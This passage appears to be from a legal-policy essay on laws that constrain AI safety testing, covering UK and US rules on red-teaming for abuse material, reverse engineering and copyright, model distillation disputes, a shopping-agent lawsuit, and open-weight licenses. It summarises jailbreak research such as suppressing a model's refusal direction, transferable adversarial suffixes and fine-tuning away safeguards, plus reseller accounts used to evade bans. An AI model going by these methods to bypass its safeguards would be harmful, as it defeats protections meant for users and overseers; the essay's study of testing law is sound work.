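The British government's answer is to let ministers authorize particular testers. An early version of the bill allowed this only for child sexual abuse image generators. In November 2025 the government extended the power to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and other outputs connected with child abuse, such as advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*).

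Section 111 of the resulting act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. The tester must be investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so. The defense can also cover acts "in connection with" a test, which might include keeping a result long enough for an engineer to fix the flaw.

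The act sets no qualifications for testers. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the memorandum adds government officials. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects "a small number of organisations". The act does not exclude university laboratories, but nobody has promised that they will be included.

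The offenses listed for England and Wales include making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. The list also covers written material, including guidance on abusing children, so the defense could apply to tests of chatbots as well as image generators. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, and the Secretary of State can amend all three lists by regulation.

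The list omits the offense, in force since June 29, 2026, of making, adapting or supplying a tool for generating purported intimate images. This could cause trouble for a tester who fine-tunes an ordinary model to see how easily it becomes such a tool. They would have to rely on the offense's own defenses, for example that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, or that they acted to prevent crime. The list also omits the Computer Misuse Act, and the defense does not override contracts. A charity with the government's authorization might therefore still need a provider's permission to bypass the safeguards on a hosted model.

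The act leaves most of the practical rules to regulations or to the Secretary of State:

- **Conditions.** The regulations can set them, or the Secretary of State can decide them case by case. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult experts on how to stop material from leaking, what limits to place on tests and how to protect the wellbeing of the people who do them.
- **Changes and fees.** The regulations can let the Secretary of State vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and charge testers for the cost of running the scheme.
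- **Penalties.** The regulations can create offenses for breaching the conditions, punishable only with a fine.

Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Parliament doesn't vote on individual authorizations, which the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Lord Hanson promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), but the act requires neither.

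By November 2025, the UK Government had not decided whether it needed the new offense for testers who break their conditions. A fine seems lenient next to the prison terms for the underlying crimes, but it would suit someone who carelessly stored a test record on the wrong server. Someone who used an authorization to collect images should lose the defense and face the ordinary charges. The regulations will need to specify which breaches remove the defense.

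The commencement section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 brought the testing provisions into force on June 29, 2026, two months after the act was passed. These provisions only give the Secretary of State the power to create the defense by regulation. There appear to be no regulations yet, so a British tester is probably no better protected than before the act.

This delay matters more because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also creates an offense of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026, the act's official text still marked that offense as not in force. Once it takes effect, a researcher who downloads an offender's modified model to study it could commit a crime without producing any images. The factsheet describes the testing defense as the way for relevant organizations to possess these models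 lawfully. The government should therefore have the regulations ready before it brings the new offense into force.

### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent scheme. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported in September 2025 that neither companies nor researchers had any federal protection for testing whether models can produce this material. AI-generated material is generally illegal, but the Supreme Court held in 2002 that the First Amendment protects some images made without real children. Congress then created narrower offenses. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene images that show no real child, and the government appealed.

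A tester would be unwise to rely on these exceptions, because a model may have been trained on photographs of real children and can reproduce a recognizable face. The tester can't know beforehand whether it will.

Federal law also offers a defense to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but it doesn't cover producing the images. The defense helps someone who finds one by accident, but is of little use for systematic testing. If a model fails in 1% of trials, 300 trials have about a 58% chance of producing three or more illegal images.

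Some states have exceptions for testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse material* reports that Arkansas enacted one in April 2025, in a law that banned possession of computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. The exception covers good-faith AI safety evaluations. But the Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer. An independent researcher who gets no response from the developer would probably not qualify. A tester who does qualify could still be prosecuted under federal law, because a state can't grant exceptions to it.

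Two recent federal bills deal with related problems:

- A 2025 bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim concerns abuse material in training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data*. That is useful for cleaning a dataset, but apparently doesn't permit anyone to test what the finished model can produce.
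- The Safe Cloud Storage Act passed the Senate in May 2026. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes protection for approved cloud companies that store illegal material for law enforcement agencies. An AI developer testing its own model is not doing that.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow federal safe harbor for red-teaming. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute such tests, much as it did for security research in 2022. However, a later administration could withdraw either that letter or an executive order with the same effect. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work on a large scale.

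### Indirect tests and what they miss

Developers who can't run the direct test have to infer the answer from lawful ones. AISI calls these methods "indirect and imperfect".

One method is to test component concepts separately. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, reasons that a model able to depict children and, separately, adult nudity can combine them. This is a sensible warning sign, but many general-purpose image models would show it. The method also tests only what the model has learned, not whether the product's filters would block the combination.

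A model that seems to lack one of the concepts isn't necessarily safe either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained on automatically filtered data. The filter removed about 94% of the data for a particular concept, such as images of children, but the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. This is good evidence against relying on automatic filtering, though it doesn't prove that removing all the data would fail, since the remaining 6% may have been enough to teach the model the concept.

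Developers can also check the training data by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with lists of fingerprints from known abuse material, so nobody has to look at the pictures. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used this and other methods to find more than 3,000 suspected items in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. Fingerprinting works well for images investigators have catalogued, but it misses new ones. Clean data also doesn't stop a model from combining innocent concepts into abusive images. Outsiders usually can't check a hosted model's training data, because the company keeps it secret.

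A safeguard review tests the filters one at a time. Engineers can send forbidden requests to the prompt filter with the image generator switched off, then test the output filter on lawful pictures. It is harder to work out how the filters perform together. If each misses 1% of what it should catch, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts when their mistakes are unrelated, but once in 100 when they make the same mistakes. Only a test of the whole system can show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

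Some organizations avoid part of the problem by working with partners who may lawfully handle the material. Thorn's engineers do this, but they must wait for the partners' feedback before correcting a model that isn't performing as expected. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer.

Outsiders know little about how the large companies red-team for this material. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to principles that include such testing. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts do this testing, but did not explain how. The public therefore can't tell whether a company that promises red-teaming has tested the whole system or only its parts.

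### Objections to authorized testing

Authorized tests would create more illegal material, though probably very little, and this is the most obvious objection to them. A test of a well-protected model would produce almost none. If a model fails early, testers can stop at once, because a single image is enough to prove that the safeguards don't work. By comparison, AISI cites an Internet Watch Foundation report that found 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on a single dark-web forum in one month, and the IWF found more such images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

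Even one leaked image could harm a real child whose face appears in it. Testers could reduce this risk by using isolated computers, having software classify the outputs before any person sees them, and deleting each image as soon as they have recorded the result. They wouldn't need the old images if they had to repeat the test after a repair.

The benefit is also smaller than ministers have suggested. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the law would make AI systems "safe at the source". But according to Mithani, offenders make many of these images with open-source models, and AISI accepts that checks before release can't stop people from modifying such models afterward. Authorized testing should be most useful for hosted services, where the company can fix a flaw for every user at once. There is no direct evidence yet of how much abuse such testing would prevent, partly because the ban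 on producing these images has stopped people from trying it.

Offenders might also pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. Britain's approach is better because the government can vet each tester, withdraw an authorization, and approve a charity that doesn't work for the company.

Any such scheme favors large organizations, which can pay the fees, build secure facilities and employ specialists to support staff who see disturbing results. A small developer may be unable to do any of this, and an independent researcher almost certainly can't. In the United States, Pfefferkorn has encountered the complaint that a safe harbor would merely help "Big Tech", which critics would rather punish. But punishing a company for looking for a dangerous flaw achieves nothing, and the law can still hold the company responsible for releasing a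 model without adequate safeguards.

The more serious concern is that authorized developers would again be evaluating their own models. The government could address this by authorizing at least one body to test small developers' models at cost and repeat some of the large companies' tests. Any such body should publish the number of trials and failures, but not the prompts or images. Excluding people without secure facilities is reasonable for this material, and they can still study the published results and run lawful tests on a model's separate safeguards.

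Some campaigners want testing to be compulsory. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the defense but said testing "cannot be optional". A voluntary scheme will attract companies that already take the problem seriously, but careless companies can choose not to apply. The government has not committed to mandatory testing, though it said in a written answer in January 2026 that "no option is off the table" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

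Requiring every developer to run these tests would be a mistake, because it would spread the production of illegal images to thousands of firms and hobbyists. A better rule would require companies that offer image generators to the public to have an authorized body test the generators before release and after major changes. Even that rule would be premature until the regulations exist and there are enough authorized testers.

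### Weapons information

Laws on weapons information can create a similar problem. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without secret documents. A red-teamer who got a correct answer from a chatbot could therefore hold information they may not lawfully share. The tester probably couldn't tell whether the answer was correct, and someone with a security clearance would have to check it. Anthropic has access to that expertise because it has worked on such tests with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, but outside researchers have no comparable arrangement.

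Weapons law usually leaves testers more room because much of it restricts disclosure rather than creation, and it often depends on what a person knows or intends. In Britain, it is an offense to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses. Researchers can also ask about harmless substances that pose similar technical problems, which gives some evidence of a model's skill without producing a recipe for a weapon. As with child abuse material, these substitute tests can't show whether the safeguards would stop a request about the dangerous substance itself.

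## Interoperability testing and the line against copying a model

Developers who connect their software to an AI system seldom need the system to produce anything forbidden. The legal question for them is how much of another company's product they may study and how much they may reproduce.

Suppose a small developer is writing a tool to move a user's saved chats and settings from one assistant to another. The developer could observe the old assistant by exporting their own chats, changing a setting, exporting again and comparing the files. If the assistant has no export feature, the developer could decompile its desktop app, turning the machine-readable program back into something like source code, to see how it stores conversations. The developer could also reproduce what the old assistant does, for example by building a new assistant that accepts the same files and commands, or by training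 a new model to answer the way the old one does.

Copyright law rarely prevents people from observing software. It allows them to take software apart under certain conditions, and sometimes to reproduce an interface, but it is much more restrictive about reproducing a whole program.

### American law on taking software apart

Decompiling a program makes a copy of it, so an American developer needs a defense to copyright infringement. The leading case is *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console, but decided against a license because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Its engineers bought a console and three cartridges, decompiled the games and looked for what they had in common. They wrote a manual describing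 the interface and used it to adapt Accolade's games. A later Genesis ran only games with the letters S-E-G-A in the right place, so Accolade also copied a header of 20 to 25 bytes into its games, which were at least 500,000 bytes long.

The court held that disassembly is fair use if it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected functional elements and the person has a legitimate reason to want them. Selling compatible games was a legitimate reason, even for a competitor. But the ruling protects only the copies made while studying the program, and a finished product that copies too much can still infringe. The court also noted that people can often see what a program does on the screen, in which case they probably don't need to read its code. A developer whose old assistant offers a complete export of chats would therefore struggle to justify decompiling the app.

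In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court protected a product that competed with the console itself, a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Sony Computer Entm’t, Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Connectix's engineers made several copies of the PlayStation's built-in software while reverse engineering it, and a trial court stopped the sales. The appeals court lifted that order. The finished product contained none of Sony's code, and the number of copies the engineers had made didn't change the result.

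*Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned the copying of a software interface. For its Android phone software, Google copied roughly 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from the Java platform. These lines name and organize the functions that programmers call, and Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use. It assumed without deciding that copyright protected the lines, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Google v. Oracle* points out, and the Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) calls the holding relatively narrow. The decision still helps an AI company whose programming interface accepts the same commands as a rival's, so that customers can switch without rewriting their software.

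Fair use doesn't excuse breaking a digital lock, which Section 1201 forbids separately. To break one lawfully, developers need Section 1201(f), reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. They must have lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of the program, and their sole purpose must be to find the elements they need to make an independently created program work with other programs. The information must not have been readily available to them already, and the work must not infringe copyright. They can build tools for the job and share what they learn, but only to enable interoperability, which the statute defines as the ability of programs to exchange information and use what they have exchanged. Moving chats between assistants fits this definition well, but testing a model for racial bias or copying its abilities does not.

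Volunteers wrote a free server called bnetd so that people could play Blizzard's games together without using Blizzard's own service. A trial court rejected their Section 1201(f) defense. On appeal, CCIA and OSAIA (2005), two industry groups, argued that an independently created program can perform the same function as the original and still qualify for the defense. The volunteers lost again, partly because bnetd didn't check whether a player's copy of the game was genuine, so it also worked with pirated copies.

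### European law and the force of contracts

The EU's Software Directive gives similar permissions. Under Article 5(3), anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test it to work out the ideas behind it while running it in ways they are entitled to. Article 6 permits decompilation without the owner's consent when it is indispensable for interoperability. Anyone who decompiles a program on this basis must keep to the parts needed for interoperability, and can't use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in expression. Article 8 makes any contract term that contradicts these rights void. The UK kept equivalent rules after it left the EU.

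Article 6 does not cover an evaluator who decompiles an assistant's app to find out whether it secretly records users, because that evaluator isn't trying to connect anything to it. *The EC Directive on the Legal Protection of Computer Programs*, an early law-review article on the original version of the directive, asks whether the directive allows reverse engineering beyond what interoperability requires. In 2021 the EU's top court allowed a lawful purchaser to decompile a program to correct errors, which may help some security testers.

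One long dispute shows how differently EU and US law treat contracts. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of a statistics program from the American company SAS, studied how it behaved and wrote a program that did the same things. SAS said this broke its license. In 2012 the EU's top court held that copyright does not protect a program's functions, and that a license can't stop a lawful user from studying them. SAS also sued in North Carolina, where the courts enforced the license's ban on reverse engineering. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment of about $79 million against World Programming for breach of contract, fraud and unfair trade practices.

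American courts have occasionally rejected software license bans on reverse engineering. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a case in Open Casebook's *Reverse Engineering*, an appeals court refused to enforce a ban on decompiling a copy-protection program because the Louisiana law that allowed the ban conflicted with federal copyright law. Later decisions, including the one on bnetd, have mostly upheld such bans.

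Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering. IPWatchdog's *Reverse Engineering and the Law* (2021) explains that reverse engineering, if done correctly, is not an "improper means" of getting information under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act. Article 3 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people learn a secret by taking apart or testing a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess and that no contractual or other valid duty bars them from examining.

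| Rule | What it allows | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Decompiling to reach functional elements when there is no other way | Usually, although *Vault* is an exception |
| Section 1201(f) | Breaking a digital lock for interoperability | The company can still sue for breach of contract |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product | The company can still sue for breach of contract |
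| Software Directive, Article 5(3) | Observing, studying and testing a program while using it | No |
| Software Directive, Article 6 | Decompiling when it is indispensable for interoperability | No |
| Trade Secrets Directive, Article 3 | Studying or taking apart a product | Yes, unless another law makes the term void |

### Model weights and outputs

Judges and legislators made these rules for programs, which are instructions that people write. Model weights are numbers that a training process calculates and a separate program uses to produce text. A court might treat them as part of a program or as data. It might also decide that copyright doesn't protect them, since American copyright requires a human author. No court appears to have settled this.

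Researchers wouldn't necessarily benefit if weights had no copyright. In 2015 the EU's top court ruled on a website that had collected flight data from Ryanair against the airline's terms. It held that if EU database law did not protect the data, the user rights guaranteed by that law did not apply either, so Ryanair could restrict use by contract. By the same reasoning, if weights are not a program, a license could forbid studying them and Article 8 would not void the ban.

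Section 1201(f) and Article 5(3) both protect someone with the right to use a copy of a program, but users of hosted models never receive a copy. A subscriber might argue that they are using the copy on the provider's server, but the provider would reply that it sold them a service. The developer of the chat-moving tool is much safer working on the assistant's phone or desktop app, because it is an ordinary program.

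Providers have little copyright in what their models write. The Copyright Office won't register material that lacks human authorship, and the big chatbot companies' terms generally give users whatever rights exist in the answers. A researcher who saves 50,000 answers therefore hasn't clearly copied anything the provider owns, though an author might object if the answers reproduce their book. A provider that objects to the copying has to rely mostly on its contract.

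### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict both reverse engineering and using the service to build competitors. The ban on reverse engineering is the less restrictive of the two because it targets source code and the service's inner workings. It is unlikely to cause problems for a developer who sends a chatbot harmless requests to learn how it formats tables. Companies also usually make an exception where the law doesn't allow the ban, as is often the case in Europe.

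The ban on building competitors affects more AI research, and Article 8 doesn't help against it because the Software Directive doesn't cover training a model on another model's answers. It is also hard to say what counts as competing. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small model called Alpaca on about 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. They released it for noncommercial research only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. Alpaca was hardly a commercial threat to OpenAI, but a company trying to stop such a project could argue that people might use the free model instead of paying for the company's model.

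### How distillation works

Alpaca is an example of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". A developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to produce the rest. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large one.

For a prompt *x*, the teacher gives each possible answer *y* a probability *p*(*y*|*x*), and the student gives it *q*(*y*|*x*). Training the student means minimizing the cross-entropy,

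−Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) log *q*(*y*|*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A customer of a typical hosted model can't see *p*, but each answer is a random draw from it. If the customer averages −log *q*(*y*|*x*) over enough answers, the result approaches the same quantity. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

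### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also says that they used gray-market resellers to get around regional bans, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

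Some details in the advisory are wrong or irrelevant. It dates DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The advisory says these models helped to train DeepSeek's R1, which first came out in January 2025, before either of them was released. It also lists the smaller version of gpt-oss among the models that Moonshot distilled, though that model's license lets anyone use it. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

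China's Ministry of Commerce had already denied an earlier version of the charge in July 2026, saying that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

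Both governments accept that distillation is a standard method. The American advisory calls it a "legitimate and useful technique", and a Reuters report on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, says the dispute is about unauthorized extraction. The fact that distillation is common therefore doesn't settle it. A company can distill its own model, or an open-weight one whose license allows it, without wronging anybody. But if it buys access through resellers to get around a ban and then trains a rival model, it at least breaks the provider's terms.

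That may also be theft of trade secrets, but this is less certain. American law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so using false accounts could count against a distiller even though the law allows reverse engineering. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be improper, although anyone could look up a single quote on the same website. A provider could make a similar argument about a chatbot's answers.

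### Telling a test from a copy

An evaluator and a distiller can look much the same in the provider's logs. Both run scripts that send many prompts on varied subjects, and both save every answer. The evaluator then scores the answers, while the distiller trains a model on them, but both do this on their own computers, where the provider can't see it.

Query volume distinguishes safety testing from distillation only at the extremes. A safety test with 300,000 prompts and 500-token answers produces 150 million tokens, far fewer than the billions in the advisory. But the Stanford team needed only 52,000 examples to train Alpaca, so a small distillation project can send fewer prompts than a thorough safety test.

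The advisory tells AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A researcher who opens an account to run one large test would match both descriptions. The advisory also recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. An evaluator flagged by mistake would unknowingly measure altered answers and might publish a false result about the model's safety. That is worse for research than a suspension, which the evaluator would at least notice. Companies should exempt registered researchers from altered responses and, when an evaluator asks, disclose whether any of their results were affected.

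Whether a tester has copied a model should depend on what they do with its answers. Using them only to calculate scores, or to train a program that grades other answers, isn't copying. Training a replacement for the model is, and should require the provider's permission unless a license already gives it. A researcher might also train a small student model on a teacher model's answers to find out, for instance, whether the teacher's refusals carry over. This is technically copying, but it does the provider almost no harm if the student stays in the laboratory. Companies could easily allow it in their terms. Until they do, the researcher should ask first or use an open-weight teacher.

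### An agent that a shopping site does not want

AI agents can connect two services without anyone studying the code of either. For example, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop in a user's Amazon account using Amazon's ordinary web pages. Amazon objects to this, even though the user has given permission.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the agent so that Amazon could recognize and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures* because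 Perplexity had continued after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

The appeals court vacated that injunction in August, treating the user as the one accessing Amazon. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on this ground and were concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the agent and left the August ruling in place.

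The ruling leaves users more legally exposed than Perplexity is. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. If *Power Ventures* applies to them, a user who continues after Amazon has personally told them to stop would be in the weakest position.

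Goldman also fairly points out that site owners need a legal way to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more control than they need if the law lets them. The appeals court thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Customers have a good claim to choose the tools they use in their own accounts. But that claim is weaker when an agent hides what it is, because the site then can't tell a shopping assistant from an attack.

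A researcher who tests whether such an agent overspends is usually also the account holder, so they can't shift responsibility to a user. If they use one account in their own name, the risk under the federal act is low, though Amazon could close the account. The risk would be higher for someone who sent a hundred fake shoppers after a warning. The researcher should let the agent identify itself and, if Amazon blocks it, move the test to a mock shop. A mock shop would still show whether the agent overspends, but not how it handles Amazon's real pages.

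### When taking software apart becomes cheap

Until recently, few people decompiled whole commercial games because it took so long. Hobbyists usually aim for a "matching" decompilation, source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original. The administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects, says that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years.

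The site announced on October 15, 2026, that it was closing because AI had broken the community (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Models such as GPT-6 Astra had become good at the work, and newcomers were using AI to finish volunteers' projects without contributing to them, or to rush out poor versions of the games for other machines. Some other decompilation communities have also given up (McClure, 2026, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*). The administrator has reason to resent the newcomers, and says that good results still take human guidance and review. But people also released mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs that month, so the change isn't confined to games.

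The main copyright rules still work, because they depend on a developer's purpose and on what ends up in the finished product. Neither *Sega* nor Article 6 lets anyone publish a game's reconstructed source code, even if an AI agent produced it in a weekend. However, far more people can now break these rules, and a company can't sue them all. Permissive rules were also easier to justify when reverse engineering was slow. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer argued in 2002 that its cost and delay usually gave the original developer enough of a head start to recover their investment, but AI has since removed much of that head start.

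Easier reverse engineering also changes how some of the legal tests apply. If an agent can work out a file format by watching a program run, a developer can no longer claim that decompiling the program was the only way to learn the format, as *Sega* requires. American law doesn't protect a trade secret that others can readily discover by proper means, so secrets inside software that a company sells to the public may lose protection.

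AI also makes clean rooms harder to trust. In a clean room, programmers write their own version of a program from a description of what it does, without seeing the original code. Small game developers told 404 Media, Koebler's publication, that people regularly use AI to clone their games this way. But the model's training data may have included the original code, perhaps from a leak, and the person using the model can't easily prove otherwise.

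Companies can protect themselves by keeping more of their software on their own servers, where nobody can decompile it. This would also hurt testers, who would have no copy to study.

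## Local experimentation on open-weight models

A researcher who has a copy of a model can study it without the cooperation of the company that made it. A computer with about 16 gigabytes of memory can run the smaller version of gpt-oss, and the larger version fits on a single data-center processor with 80 gigabytes. The biggest open-weight models need several such processors. Many researchers rent these from a cloud company, so they are again subject to a usage policy and can lose their accounts.

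### What a copy can and cannot show

A downloaded model doesn't change on its own, so another laboratory can repeat a test years later, though repeating it exactly takes some care. The researcher can fix the random numbers that decide which word the model picks, but different processors may round calculations slightly differently, which can change one word and then everything after it. Hobbyists also often compress a model to fit their computer's memory, which can change its behavior. A careful report therefore names the software, hardware and compression as well as the model.

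Researchers can also study and change the internal activity of a model they run locally. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Someone with an ordinary hosted account can count refusals but can't change the model's internal activity.

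Safety testing sometimes requires retraining a model. Anyone can modify an open-weight model after its release, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing its worst-case risk means analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A researcher who tests only the released version will probably underestimate the danger.

A model's weights don't reveal where a behavior came from. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights without the training data and code. If a model gives women worse career advice, a local researcher can measure the bias and perhaps find the internal activity behind it, but usually can't trace the bias to particular training documents.

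Local tests also reveal little about deployed products. If gpt-oss gives bad medical advice on a laptop, ChatGPT may not, because it runs different models with its own instructions and filters. Some weaknesses do carry over. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed adversarial suffixes on small open-weight models and tried them on hosted ones. The suffixes often worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. A local result therefore gives researchers good reason to test the product, but they still need to run that test before drawing conclusions about it.

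### Two licenses

Open-weight licenses differ greatly in what they let a researcher do. OpenAI supplements gpt-oss's Apache 2.0 license with a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under its own license, with a longer list of forbidden uses.

| | gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | Llama 4 (Meta's license and use policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone | Not individuals living in the EU or companies based there; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
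| Removing safeguards | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Publishing a modified version | Allowed, with the license, existing notices and a note of the changed files | Allowed, with Meta's license, the words "Built with Llama" and a name that starts with "Llama" |
| Suing over the model | A patent suit ends the user's patent license | A suit claiming that the model infringes the user's intellectual property ends the whole license |

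A researcher who fine-tunes Llama 4 to see whether its refusals survive probably breaks Meta's license, which bans removing safeguards, even if the work is done on an offline laptop. Yet the Singapore Consensus calls for this kind of test. Meta has no account to close and may never find out about the test, though publishing the results would disclose it. A university's lawyers might reasonably recommend using a model with an Apache license instead.

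The lawsuit clause dates from the Llama 2 license of July 2023. Under that license, a novelist who downloaded the model, got it to reproduce pages of their book and then sued Meta for infringement would have lost the right to keep testing it. Meta kept similar wording in later versions, but with Llama 3.1 in 2024 it dropped a separate ban on using the model's outputs to improve other companies' models.

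No license exempts a researcher from criminal law, including bans on certain images. Data-protection law can also apply to a researcher who trains a local model on other people's messages. The researcher becomes responsible for those messages, even though no AI company sees them. The EU's data-protection regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, but a study meant for publication wouldn't qualify.

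### The AI Act's exclusions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes several kinds of work that a local researcher might do, but each exclusion is narrower than it first appears.

The EU AI Act's exclusion for science covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and their output. The linguist who downloads gpt-oss to study a minority language can't rely on this exclusion for the original model, because OpenAI made it for general use. The act's preamble says that any other AI system used in research remains subject to the act. The linguist's fine-tuned version is more likely to qualify if it exists only for the study, but not if the university starts using it to translate letters to students.

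Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules. Read literally, it also does not cover outsiders who test a model already on the market, as most outside evaluators do.

The exclusion for personal use frees individuals from the duties of a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The activity must be purely personal and non-professional, so a hobbyist experimenting at the weekend qualifies, but a journalist working on a story from home does not. The exclusion doesn't cover the duties of a provider, which a hobbyist might acquire by releasing a model.

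A researcher who falls outside all three exclusions usually still has few duties under the act. Most duties on deployers concern high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing, and testing a chatbot in a laboratory is not a high-risk use. The exclusions matter more to someone who builds a hiring tool for an experiment, because without them the tool might have to meet the rules for commercial hiring tools.

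Lawmakers amended the act in July 2026 but left these three exclusions unchanged. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the changes postponed many of the high-risk duties until December 2027 and banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban does not cover accidental generation and should not prevent red-teaming for child abuse material where national law provides a defense. The regulation doesn't create that defense, so it gives no added protection to researchers in countries without one.

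### When a modifier becomes a provider

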